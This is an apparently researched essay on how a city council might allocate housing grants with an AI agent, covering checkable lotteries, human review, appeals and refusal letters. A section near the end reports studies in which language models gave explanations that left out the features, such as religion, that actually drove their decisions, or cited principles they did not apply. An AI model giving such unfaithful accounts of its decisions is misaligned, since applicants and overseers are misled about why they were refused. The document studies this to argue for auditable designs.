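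If *p* is the chance for each of the 30 families, each of the 15 has a chance of 2*p*. The chances must add up to the number of grants:

15 × 2*p* + 30 × *p* = 15

So 60*p* = 15, and *p* is one quarter. Each of the 15 families has a 50% chance and each of the 30 has a 25% chance. On average, half of the 15 grants go to each group.

These weights come from the same criterion as the score, so they avoid Jølstad and Gustavsson's objection to tiebreakers. But they reflect only how much the agent's readings vary. If the mother's file contains the wrong wages, every reading will repeat the mistake, and she will get too low a weight.

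A council might try to run this draw by putting two slips in a drum for each of the 15 families and one for each of the 30, then pulling out slips until 15 different families have won. This seems right, but it gives different chances:

| Method | Each of the 15 families | Each of the 30 families |
|---|---|---|
| Equal draw | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Intended weighted draw | 50% | 25% |
| Slips in a drum | 46.5% | 26.7% |

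With the drum, a family with two slips has less than twice the chance of a family with one, because a family can win only once. Each slip has roughly a 27% chance of coming out before the draw ends, which adds up to 54% for two slips. There is about a 7% chance that both would come out, and the family gains nothing from the second, so its chance of winning is about 46.5%.

Jain and colleagues use successive draws of this kind. The method meets their standard, which requires only that people with stronger claims have better odds in each round. But a council that had promised families a 50% chance would break that promise by using this method.

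The council can get the exact figures by tossing a coin first. If it lands heads, the council draws seven winners from the 15 families and eight from the 30. If it lands tails, it draws eight from the 15 and seven from the 30. Every family in a group has the same chance, which is 7/15 or 8/15 for the 15, averaging one half, and 8/30 or 7/30 for the 30, averaging one quarter.

If there are many different weights, the council can use a long tape instead. It gives each family a stretch of tape, in random order, with half a metre for a 50% chance and a quarter of a metre for a 25% chance, so the 45 stretches total 15 metres. It then marks a random point in the first metre and makes another mark every metre after that. The 15 families with a mark on their stretch win. A computer can do the same with numbers.

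According to Thomas and colleagues, a system of 35 hospitals in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland used a weighted lottery to allocate antibody treatment during the pandemic, in a scheme that covered more than 10,000 people. The city would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the trouble. An equal draw is easier to explain, and if the readings vary for reasons that have little to do with need, the weights will add nothing useful.

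### A draw that anyone can check

None of this will help if the mother believes a neighbour who tells her that the draw was fixed. The council can ask her to trust its officials, but it would do better to let her check the result, which it can do in four steps:

1. Give each family in the band a code, and publish the full list of codes and weights before the draw.
2. Announce the exact rule for choosing the winners, and name a public source of random numbers that don't exist yet, such as next Saturday's national lottery.
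3. When the numbers come out, combine them with each family's code and put the result through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random.
4. Sort the families by these numbers. In an equal draw, the first 15 win.

The same text always produces the same hash, so anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation and get the same winners. A local newspaper or a tenants' group can do this for everyone, so the mother doesn't have to do it herself. For the weighted draw, the council can use another hash in place of the coin toss, then sort the two groups separately.

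The council should fix the list before the lottery numbers are drawn, because officials who could change it afterwards could try different codes until a friend won. If they generated their own random numbers, they could redraw until they liked the result and publish only the last draw. The council should also say in advance what will happen if the national lottery is cancelled or a winning family withdraws. A freed grant could go to the next family in the sorted order, so nobody would have an excuse to hold another draw.

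Each new round of grants needs new random numbers. A family that kept an unlucky number from one year to the next would lose every time. If several cities used the same lottery numbers and identified families by the same national identity numbers, they could all refuse the same people. Adding the city's name and the date to the text before calculating the hash would prevent both problems.

Asking the AI agent to pick 15 names at random would be simpler, but nobody could check how it had chosen them. The agent can prepare the files and explain the rules, as long as it has no part in the draw.

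A checkable draw proves only that the council chose fairly among the families on the list. A family that the agent wrongly placed below the band has no code, so it cannot win even if the draw is fair. The council should therefore tell all 100 applicants which group they are in, and why, in time to correct any mistakes.

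## Human involvement, hearings and appeals

When an applicant reports a mistake in her file, the reviewer needs the time to look at it and the power to change the result. The reviewer could be a housing official, a panel or the AI agent itself. The council has to decide whether the agent may refuse people on its own, and what they can do about a refusal. People care a great deal about having a human involved, although some of the involvement they welcome would not help them.

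### Human or machine

In three online studies from 2022, people mostly wanted a human to decide even though they saw AI as more impartial. Participants in the first study imagined applying to one company where an experienced manager would assess them and another where an AI program would. They rated the AI as clearly more impartial, but 76.7% preferred the manager. Some may have wanted a human because humans can be swayed, as participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that a machine would ignore their charm.

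In the second study, participants chose between a biased human and an AI that ignored features such as age and gender. When the human's bias would help them, 63% chose the human. When it would hurt them, 19% did, and when they did not know whether it would help or hurt them, 63% chose the AI. In the third study, some participants imagined that people in their profession looked down on them. This raised the share who wanted an AI interviewer from 19.3% to 41.4%, so most still chose a human. A family that past caseworkers have treated with contempt may have good reason to prefer the agent.

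*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with real money in which players who could vote on who would redistribute their earnings chose an algorithm over a human just over 63% of the time. Most of the 362 participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The human or the algorithm then redistributed the tokens within pairs of players. The algorithm was based on what 506 people in a survey had considered fair.

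The researchers also introduced a possible source of favouritism in some groups by revealing which of two paintings each player and the human decider had preferred. This made no difference to the votes, so fear of bias does not seem to explain them.

Players were nevertheless slightly more satisfied when a human had decided, and getting the decider they had voted for did not make them happier. Inconsistency mattered much more: decisions that fitted no single principle of fairness lowered fairness ratings by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. About 12% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 5% of the humans', because the algorithm settled each kind of token separately. It might share out what one player had earned by talent but leave what the other had won by luck. Players tolerated a principle they disagreed with if the decider stuck to it. An agent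 that gives great weight to children in one file and hardly any in the next would probably annoy applicants for the same reason.

The experiment may have suited an algorithm because the task only involved counting tokens, and players had no circumstances to explain. These results are also fairly old for research on AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in two waves about decisions such as loans and hiring, and found that acceptance of AI deciders had fallen.

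### What job seekers chose in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. About three-quarters of them said that an AI system had evaluated them before. Each participant chose eight times which of two hiring systems they would rather face.

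The researchers randomly varied who made the decision and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also varied whether it offered an explanation, an opt-out (human evaluation from the start for anyone who asked), an appeal to a human after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

| Change to the system | Rise in its chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
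|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Taking the two kinds of human involvement together, a human raised a system's chances by 27.2 points, about as much as preventing two-thirds of wrongful rejections. If an employer buys a much more accurate system but removes the human, applicants may therefore like it no better than the old one. Job seekers valued an appeal no less when a human was already involved and, if anything, valued it slightly more.

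The second row of the table is troubling because the human considers only the people who pass the AI's screening, so anyone screened out has no more human involvement than under a fully automatic system. Job seekers still valued this arrangement only three points less than one in which the human could see everybody, and the difference did not grow when the AI made more mistakes. If the city's agent removed the 30 lowest scorers and an official chose among the other 70, the council could advertise that a human decides, but the agent alone would have refused those 30 families.

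Job seekers may also undervalue audits because an audit looks for patterns across many cases, while an appeal is something they can use themselves. But a young British liver patient could not have shown from her own file that the score put younger people at a disadvantage, because that required comparing patients.

Laws differ in which of these protections they require. Wang and colleagues explain that the European Union's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to face certain fully automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the result. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one.

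The researchers also asked whether an employer has the right to make hiring decisions using AI, which is close to perceived legitimacy. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, while intention to apply to such employers averaged 3.24. About 8% of job seekers doubted the employer's right but meant to apply anyway. A city should be even more careful about treating a long list of applicants as a sign of approval, since a family facing eviction can't easily apply elsewhere.

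### Why people value appeals

Appeals may be popular because they correct mistakes. If that were the only reason, people should value appeals more when a system makes more mistakes.

Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. If a system wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, appeals would reverse five of those rejections, or 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. In the experiment, each percentage-point cut in the error rate raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. Offering an appeal should therefore have raised that chance by about 7 points at the lowest error rate and 21 at the highest.

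It was worth 15 points at the lowest error rate and only 0.1 points more at the highest. Allowing for chance, the change was probably between a fall of 2.0 points and a rise of 2.2. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change under 5 points as negligible. The values of the opt-out and the audit didn't rise appreciably either.

The explanation still fails if we assume that appeals are less effective. To keep the rise to 2.2 points, appeals would have to reverse only about 8% of wrongful rejections. At the lowest error rate, an appeal that weak should be worth about one point rather than 15.

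Job seekers may value an appeal partly because it treats them as people whose objections deserve an answer. This fits Lind and Tyler's view that people look to procedures for signs of their standing. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it didn't measure what job seekers thought an appeal would achieve. They may have expected a company with a bad system to handle appeals badly too. For example, if they thought appeals would reverse half of the mistakes at the lowest error rate but only a sixth at the highest, they would expect appeals to rescue five people in both cases. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Or they may have liked each feature separately, without working out how they would combine.

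The job seekers were also making hypothetical choices, not reacting to an actual rejection, and they had to choose one of the two systems even if they disliked both. Appealing required nothing of them, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail.

Applicants need an appeal far more when an agent makes many mistakes than when it makes few, but they may want one just as much in either case. The council therefore can't rely on public demand to judge when appeals matter most.

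### Officials who only approve

Critics of human review say that an official who merely approves an agent's output reassures people without protecting them. Suppose an official gets a score and a short summary for each of the 60 refusals and spends two minutes on each case. If the agent has read an old payslip as current income, the summary will repeat the mistake, and the official will approve the refusal.

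*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. It also cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. An official who rubber-stamps decisions could be worse than no reviewer, because colleagues may assume that someone has checked the files.

But people don't always defer to a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time. Departing from a recommendation doesn't necessarily improve the decision. In another study in the review, only some judges did better than the algorithm. Extra details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, helped to predict these judges' decisions but not the weaker judges'. The better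 judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

The critics are therefore right about the official with 60 summaries, but not about human review in general. An official who phones the family or checks the date on the payslip can find a mistake that can't be seen from the score.

It is uncertain whether human review even reassures people. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about a bank that had refused a loan to a fictional customer called Kim. Some read that the process was fully automatic, and others that a bank employee checked the decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. The employee's checks made no measurable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was.

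Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differs partly because their job seekers read that a human "decides", not that a human supervises. If so, a council could win acceptance by calling an official the decision-maker even if the official approves everything. Applicants would accept refusals because of a false belief about the procedure, as the plaintiff in the staged hearing did.

Reviewers also can't correct cases they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The bank employee in Kim's case saw only decisions the algorithm made with low confidence. Under that rule, a housing agent that gave a desperate family a very low score with high confidence would never send the file to an official. The council should have officials read some of the high-confidence refusals as well as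 the files in the tie band.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that responsibility must lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A housing manager who signs the letters but can't change a score doesn't meet that standard, though the signature arguably makes somebody answerable. The signature also adds little to the council's own responsibility, since the council chose to use the agent.

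AI can help people carry out a genuine review in less time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that checks court files for defects and points reviewers to the passages and tables behind each recommendation. In a simulated court, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. The city's agent could link each figure in its summary to the document it came from, so an official can see at once that a payslip is from before March.

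On this evidence, the council should not let the agent refuse applicants on its own. Adding an official at the end of the process is not enough, because the official also needs the original file, time to contact the applicant, and authority to change the result without having to explain every departure from the score to a manager who wants the scheme to close on time.

### What a hearing can change

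Someone who receives an unfavourable decision from an algorithm may want to know how to get a better result next time, or may want to show that this result was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls the first recourse and the second contestability. Recourse makes sense for a loan applicant, who can pay off a debt and reapply. It is almost useless to someone refused a housing grant for insufficient need, who would have to become poorer to qualify. That applicant needs what *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes as information she can use to demand that the decision be revoked, such as the income figure the agent used.

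Appeals did improve people's opinion of the bank in Kim's case. Yurrita and colleagues tested two kinds. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reconsider. In the other, a new person would make a fresh decision using the original information. Both made the procedure seem fairer than having no appeal. There was no measurable difference between them overall, though people considered the second kind more ethical.

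Neither kind of appeal convinced participants that Kim had a real voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information, and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. They rated Kim's influence over the result below −1 in every version. In their comments, 47 of the 267 participants wanted customers to be able to discuss the decision with a human. Participants were judging somebody else's refusal, so a person in Kim's position might have given harsher ratings.

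An appeal form is a poor substitute for a conversation, but a conversation can also do harm if it has no visible effect. Suppose an applicant spends an hour telling the agent about mould, her son's asthma and a landlord who won't answer the phone, then receives a letter with the same score and no mention of what she said. She now resents both losing and the council wasting her time by pretending to listen. People often value being heard even when it changes nothing, but probably not once they believe that nobody listened.

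The council can reduce this risk by telling her before the hearing what it can change. For example, it can correct a fact, add a missing document or rescore the file. The reply should list what she said, what the council checked and whether her score changed. If the decision is already final and the hearing can't change it, the council should call the hearing a chance to give feedback, not an appeal.

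Some people will want to challenge the rules themselves. When Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would contest about a loan refusal, 28 named the factors or their weights, and 10 objected to any use of AI. A reviewer who has to apply the city's criterion can't settle either complaint for one family without being unfair to the others. The council should collect these objections and answer them in public before the next round.

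### Letting people try for a better allocation

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, went further than an appeal by letting people change the allocation themselves. In their study, 71 people in 23 groups divided up snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm shared the items out. The group then saw everyone's preferences, tried other allocations on screen and discussed whether to change the result.

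Only 22% of the groups changed the algorithm's allocation, but all of them considered it fair after having the chance to change it. Many participants had tried to improve on it and found they couldn't without making somebody worse off. Others liked hearing why people wanted things. One woman wanted an item for her flight, and another participant thought this was a good reason to let her have it.

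The experiment had no comparison group that went without the discussion, and losing a chocolate bar matters far less than losing a home. But a survey in *Position* (2026) also found that people want to be able to change a result. It asked them to rank equally accurate AI systems for allocating kidneys, and their first choice was a system that reasons as a thoughtful person would, is easy to understand and can be modified.

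Before scoring begins, the city could invite some applicants to a session about invented families, since it can't let applicants vote on each other's grants or read each other's files. The participants could move a grant from one family to another, see who loses it, and argue about whether the agent's choice was better. This would teach them how scarcity works without asking them to approve their own refusal, and it might show the council a fault in its criterion.

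Displayed scores can also discourage people from saying they are unhappy. Seven participants found this hard to say because, by the numbers on the screen, they had done well. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more and was happy to take it. A third participant pointed out that this would greatly reduce the giver's score, and the group kept the allocation unchanged. A housing official who opens a hearing with "you scored 58" may have the same effect on an applicant. It would be better to let the applicant describe her situation first and then compare her account with the file.

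### What the council can still offer afterwards

People who lose the main decision can still have a say in what remains to be decided. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over") (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) describes two Swedish experiments about the closure of a fictional school. In the first, 2,911 people imagined that the closure was happening in their municipality, and in the second, 3,704 imagined that their own children went to the school. The researchers varied whether officials announced the closure directly to those affected, whether they explained its benefits, and whether parents could influence how it happened, for instance by helping to plan school transport.

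People who imagined being parents were harder to win over, but all three measures improved their view of the process, the decision or the people who made it, whether or not officials had talked to parents beforehand. The researchers caution that reading about an invented closure is very different from living through one.

The equivalent for the city would be to contact refused families directly and let them help choose what happens next. One family might need a few weeks of emergency rent, while another might prefer an inspector who can force the landlord to deal with the damp. de Fine Licht and colleagues observe that many municipalities instead refer people to earlier reports or tell them that the process is over. An agent could easily send sixty such replies in an afternoon.

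### Keeping grants back for appeals

A successful appeal does little for a family if the council has already awarded every grant. The council could take a grant back from another family, but that family did nothing wrong and may already have signed a lease. Holding some grants in reserve for successful appeals is usually better.

Suppose that correct scores would put six of the 30 families below the tie band clearly above the cut and, for simplicity, that the agent made no serious mistakes in the other files. The council gives 25 grants to the top scorers and holds back four of the remaining 15, leaving 11 for the draw among the 45 families in the band. Each of those families' chances falls from 15/45, or 33%, to 11/45, or 24%.

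Four of the six misscored families appeal and win, which uses up the reserve. The other two never appeal and get nothing.

Families in the band could object that they bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes, since four more of them go without a grant than if there had been no reserve. But their 33% chance without the reserve was too high. If the agent had scored everyone correctly, 31 families would have been clearly above the cut, leaving nine grants for the band and a 20% chance for each family in it. Even with the reserve, families in the band are slightly better off than under correct scores, because two families with stronger claims have missed out.

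The council won't know in advance how many appeals will succeed. If it gives unused grants to the next families in the draw's published order, the band's chances depend on the number:

| Successful appeals | Grants from the reserve | Grants for the band | Chance for each family in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 24% |
| 6 | 4, with two families still waiting | 11 | 24% |

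Officials may be tempted to reject good appeals when the reserve of grants runs out. The people who judge appeals should therefore not know how many grants remain. If six families win their appeals and only four grants are left, the council should admit that it owes grants to the other two families and put them first in the next round.

A successful appeal should also give a family only the position it would have had without the mistake. If a corrected score puts a family in the tie band, it should get a place in the draw, not a grant. Otherwise, families could use appeals to avoid the draw. This is easier if the council gives the 25 clear winners their grants straight away, allows a few weeks for corrections, and then holds the draw. The council would then need a reserve only for mistakes found later.

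None of this helps the two families who never appeal. They may be ill, afraid of annoying the council, or assume that the computer was right. The council can't tell them from families who have accepted a correct decision. If it judged the agent by successful appeals, it would count four mistakes among the 30 low scorers when there were six.

Courts have a similar problem with people who don't respond to a lawsuit and lose by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* includes an audit of 188 such judgments in Californian debt cases. It found defects that required amendment in 32%, and in 4% the defects were serious enough that the court should not have given judgment.

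The council should therefore check refusals that nobody has challenged. If the four families who won their appeals were the only ones to appeal, 26 low scorers remain, two of them misscored. Reading ten of these files at random would give a 63% chance of finding at least one error, but only a 14% chance of finding both. Reading all 26 would take 52 hours at two hours each, which is less than the 90 hours of extra checks in the band. The council would then need six grants for corrections instead of four, and families in the band would have the same 20% chance as if all the scores had been correct from the start.

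## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

Most refused families will learn the reason from a single letter. If it doesn't mention the old wage figure that lowered their score, they have no reason to check that figure and probably won't appeal. A well-written letter can also persuade them that a bad decision was fair. The council therefore has to work out which reasons it owes them, as well as which ones they will accept.

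### What the council owes them

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a well-known answer in the 1990s, while studying how American health insurers refused treatments. They expected reasonable people to go on disagreeing about how to ration care, so they asked what would make a refusal legitimate in the meantime. Their account, called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

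- Publicity: everyone affected can find out what the decider chose and why.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources.
- Revision: people can challenge a decision, and the decider will change it if new evidence or arguments justify that.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure the decider keeps to the other three conditions.

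The British liver scheme would have failed at least two of these, since patients could not tell how their age affected their score and had no way to appeal.

One objection is that the conditions allow councils to reach different decisions about the same family. Two councils could meet all four conditions, one ranking families by need and the other by expected benefit, and a family refused by the first might have been accepted by the second. Daniels replies that general principles don't settle which criterion to use either. Most people agree that the worst-off should get some priority, but not on how much. The conditions still exclude reasons such as churchgoing, and a council that publishes its reasons must either follow them next time or explain the change. This is a good defence of a choice between reasonable criteria, but it gives less help to someone who thinks the criterion itself is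 indefensible.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test for that case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. A person can't reasonably reject a principle just because she loses under it. She has to compare her complaint with the complaints other people would have under the alternatives.

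A man below the cut can complain that the present rule gives him no chance. But if the city put all 100 applicants into one draw, a family about to be evicted could lose its grant to him and would have a stronger complaint. A mother who loses the draw in the tie band has as strong a claim as the winners, but any rule that guaranteed her a grant would take one from somebody whose claim is just as strong. A family with a clumsy caseworker, however, could reasonably reject a rule that favoured well-written files, because nobody would have an equally good complaint about dropping that rule.

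Critics object that Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, so numbers don't seem to count. Suppose the money for one family's grant could instead fix the heating in 50 flats. No tenant in a cold flat has as strong a complaint as a family on the street, so the family would get the money even if it could fix 5,000 flats. Scanlon replies that when a rescuer can save either one person or two, and the harms are equal, the second of the two could reject a principle that gave her presence no weight. That reply doesn't cover the cold flats, where the harms are unequal. The objection matters more when the council sets its housing budget than when it awards 40 similar grants to 40 households.

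### Whether reasons make a refusal seem fairer

Reasons helped a great deal in an experiment by Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, which they ran at a Max Planck Institute in Bonn. They asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge official decisions about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. They also gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. The table shows how much each kind raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason:

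| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria, and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Participants rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones when the decisions came with no reason or only a general one. The gap fell to about 0.2 points when the reason was specific to the applicant. That is encouraging for the city, although the participants were judging decisions about other people.

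The specific reasons also explained less than they seem to. The mother's letter said she could not have a place because the daycare centres she had chosen were full, but not why other children had got those places. In the daycare case this reason raised ratings more than any other, yet it would fail Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, because the same reason could be given for every refusal.

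*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found no overall benefit from explanations. Its 929 participants, also in Germany, took part in what looked like a group test of an AI system that allocated work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, and each got what they wanted in two of the four cases. Before learning the result, one group saw a blank screen, a second read a short list of the factors the system would weigh, and a third saw a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of other people's preferences.

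These explanations made no overall difference to perceived fairness, trust, acceptance or willingness to use the system. Getting the preferred option made a very large difference to all four. The evidence was also against the researchers' expectation that explanations would matter more to people who lost.

The two studies can both be right, because their participants learned different things. Participants in the Bonn study learned something about why this applicant had lost. Esch and colleagues told people how the system worked before anyone had lost, then gave the losers no reason. They note that they had explained how the decision was made but not why. The factor list resembles the general criteria in the Bonn study, which had only a modest effect. The Bonn study also didn't vary the result, so it can't show how a good reason compares with getting the daycare place.

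A council that has one page to explain a refusal should use it for the applicant's own case rather than for how the neural network works. It shouldn't expect even a good explanation to make up for the refusal.

### Reasons that say nothing

Some of the Bonn ratings are worrying because the sentence about "applicable regulations" made decisions seem fairer even though it told people nothing, since an authority should always follow the regulations. When a human had refused the graduate, that sentence made the refusal seem about as fair as a reason specific to her application did.

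The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found something similar in 1978 by having people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had a small job and gave no reason, 60% of those waiting agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same as for a real reason. But for a larger job, the empty reason did no better than none. People seem to look at a reason more carefully when they have more to lose by agreeing. A family losing a home has a lot at stake, so an empty reason may help the council less than the Bonn ratings imply.

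Telling people that a process is fair may have no effect. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students in 39 university courses who were receiving real presentation or project topics. Lecturers told students in some courses twice that the process was fair and told the others nothing about its fairness. This assurance made no difference to students' trust, satisfaction, outrage or sense of fairness, which depended strongly on whether they liked their topic.

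An empty reason does more harm when it persuades a family, because it can stop them from looking for a mistake. MacCoun's warning about winning acceptance for unfair outcomes applies here. An AI agent can make an empty reason look specific by mentioning the applicant's children and the damp in her bedroom.

### Why a model's reason may not be the real one

A faithful explanation gives the reason that produced the decision. An agent's explanation can be polite, detailed and relevant without being faithful. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without information about how it reached that answer. Models can also justify decisions they didn't make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a fixed decision and asked only for the justification.

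Nobody can yet read a model's reasons directly, so researchers usually test its explanations by changing one detail of a case. If the decision changes but the new explanation doesn't mention that detail, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this test for hiring, loans and university admissions. One AI model suggested features that might affect a decision, such as gender or formal writing. The researchers produced two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less, and gave both to the model they were testing. They counted a feature as a hidden influence if it reliably shifted decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

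Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, rejected one, treating the applicant's debt as disqualifying, and approved the other, treating the same level of debt as outweighed by good credit. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

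An effect of that size wouldn't alter most decisions. But a rejected applicant whose explanation cited her debts would try to reduce them, unaware that a different sentence about her religion could have changed the result. The researchers also found hidden effects of English proficiency and formal writing, which should worry a family with a poor caseworker.

Showing the applicant the model's step-by-step reasoning might not help explain the refusal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, which tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. When some kinds of hint influenced the models' answers, their written reasoning mentioned that influence only 25% of the time.

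A stated reason may also be wrong about what the file contains. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models questions about films and people and gave them a short profile of each possible answer. The models then had to name an option they had rejected and say what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A housing agent that made this mistake would tell a family to send an eviction notice they had already sent.

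Rastogi also added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The result did not replicate in a second group of three models. So an applicant who supplies exactly the fact cited as missing in a refusal may see no difference in the outcome. These models are much weaker than the best current models, and a question about film directors is very different from a housing file, but the test would be easy to repeat on an AI agent that allocates housing.

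Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. Other models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation.

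They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations cut their error rate by 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30). For the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of their own reasons, which makes the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* look too strong.

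Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all the observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car kill the men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

The rate for the larger models was about 7%. If it carried over to housing, which nobody has shown, about four of the city's 60 letters would seriously mislead their recipients, and the council wouldn't know which ones.

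### Explaining from the record

The council can avoid much of this by not asking the agent for its reasons. It can have the agent collect facts, apply a published rule to them with an ordinary program, and take the reasons from the stored result:

1. The council publishes a table of points before applications open.
2. The agent reads each file and fills in a form with the facts the table needs, quoting the passage that supports each one. If documents conflict or something is missing, it marks the fact as unresolved.
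3. The applicant gets the form to correct, and an official settles anything unresolved.
4. The program adds up the points.
5. The letter reports the facts and points on the form.

Similar designs exist for other decisions. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), each result comes with a code for its basis, the relevant facts and any supporting quotations, and the system flags any decision whose basis is incomplete. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a version for welfare benefits. If a file contains strong evidence that an applicant is unemployed but weak signs of a regular income, the record lists both and shows how each affected the result.

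*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) provides some evidence for keeping the rule separate from the model. The three work for Aethis, which is developing such a system, so they have an interest in the result. They tested models on rules with nested exceptions, where a requirement applies unless there is an exemption, and the exemption holds unless something overrides it. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in one set, and it got the other seven wrong again in all ten further attempts. More detailed instructions reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

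By April, the model was getting most of the seven right under the same name. This improves accuracy but is awkward for a council that has to explain in April why it refused someone in March. Aethis's own program matched the written rules in all 225 test cases, as it should because it only carries them out, but it would carry out a badly drafted rule just as reliably.

The record should therefore show which version of the model read the file. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American government agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in decisions, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new formal process.

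Hidden influences can still affect how the agent collects the facts. It might read "the landlord has been difficult" as a threat of eviction in a formal letter but not in a clumsy one. But the family can see the entry and the quotation and object to them, which it couldn't do with a weight that nobody knows about.

Using the table gives up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. The council could let an official award up to ten extra points, with a written reason, for circumstances the table leaves out. The tie band would also remain, though perhaps narrower, because some facts will be uncertain and a lead of a few points doesn't show that one family needs a grant more than another.

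### What the law requires

European law already requires explanations of what actually happened. A customer in Austria, known in court as CK, was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received implied that her credit was good.

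The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a short and understandable form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse the firm from explaining. It may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, so a plausible reason that played no part in it would not be enough.

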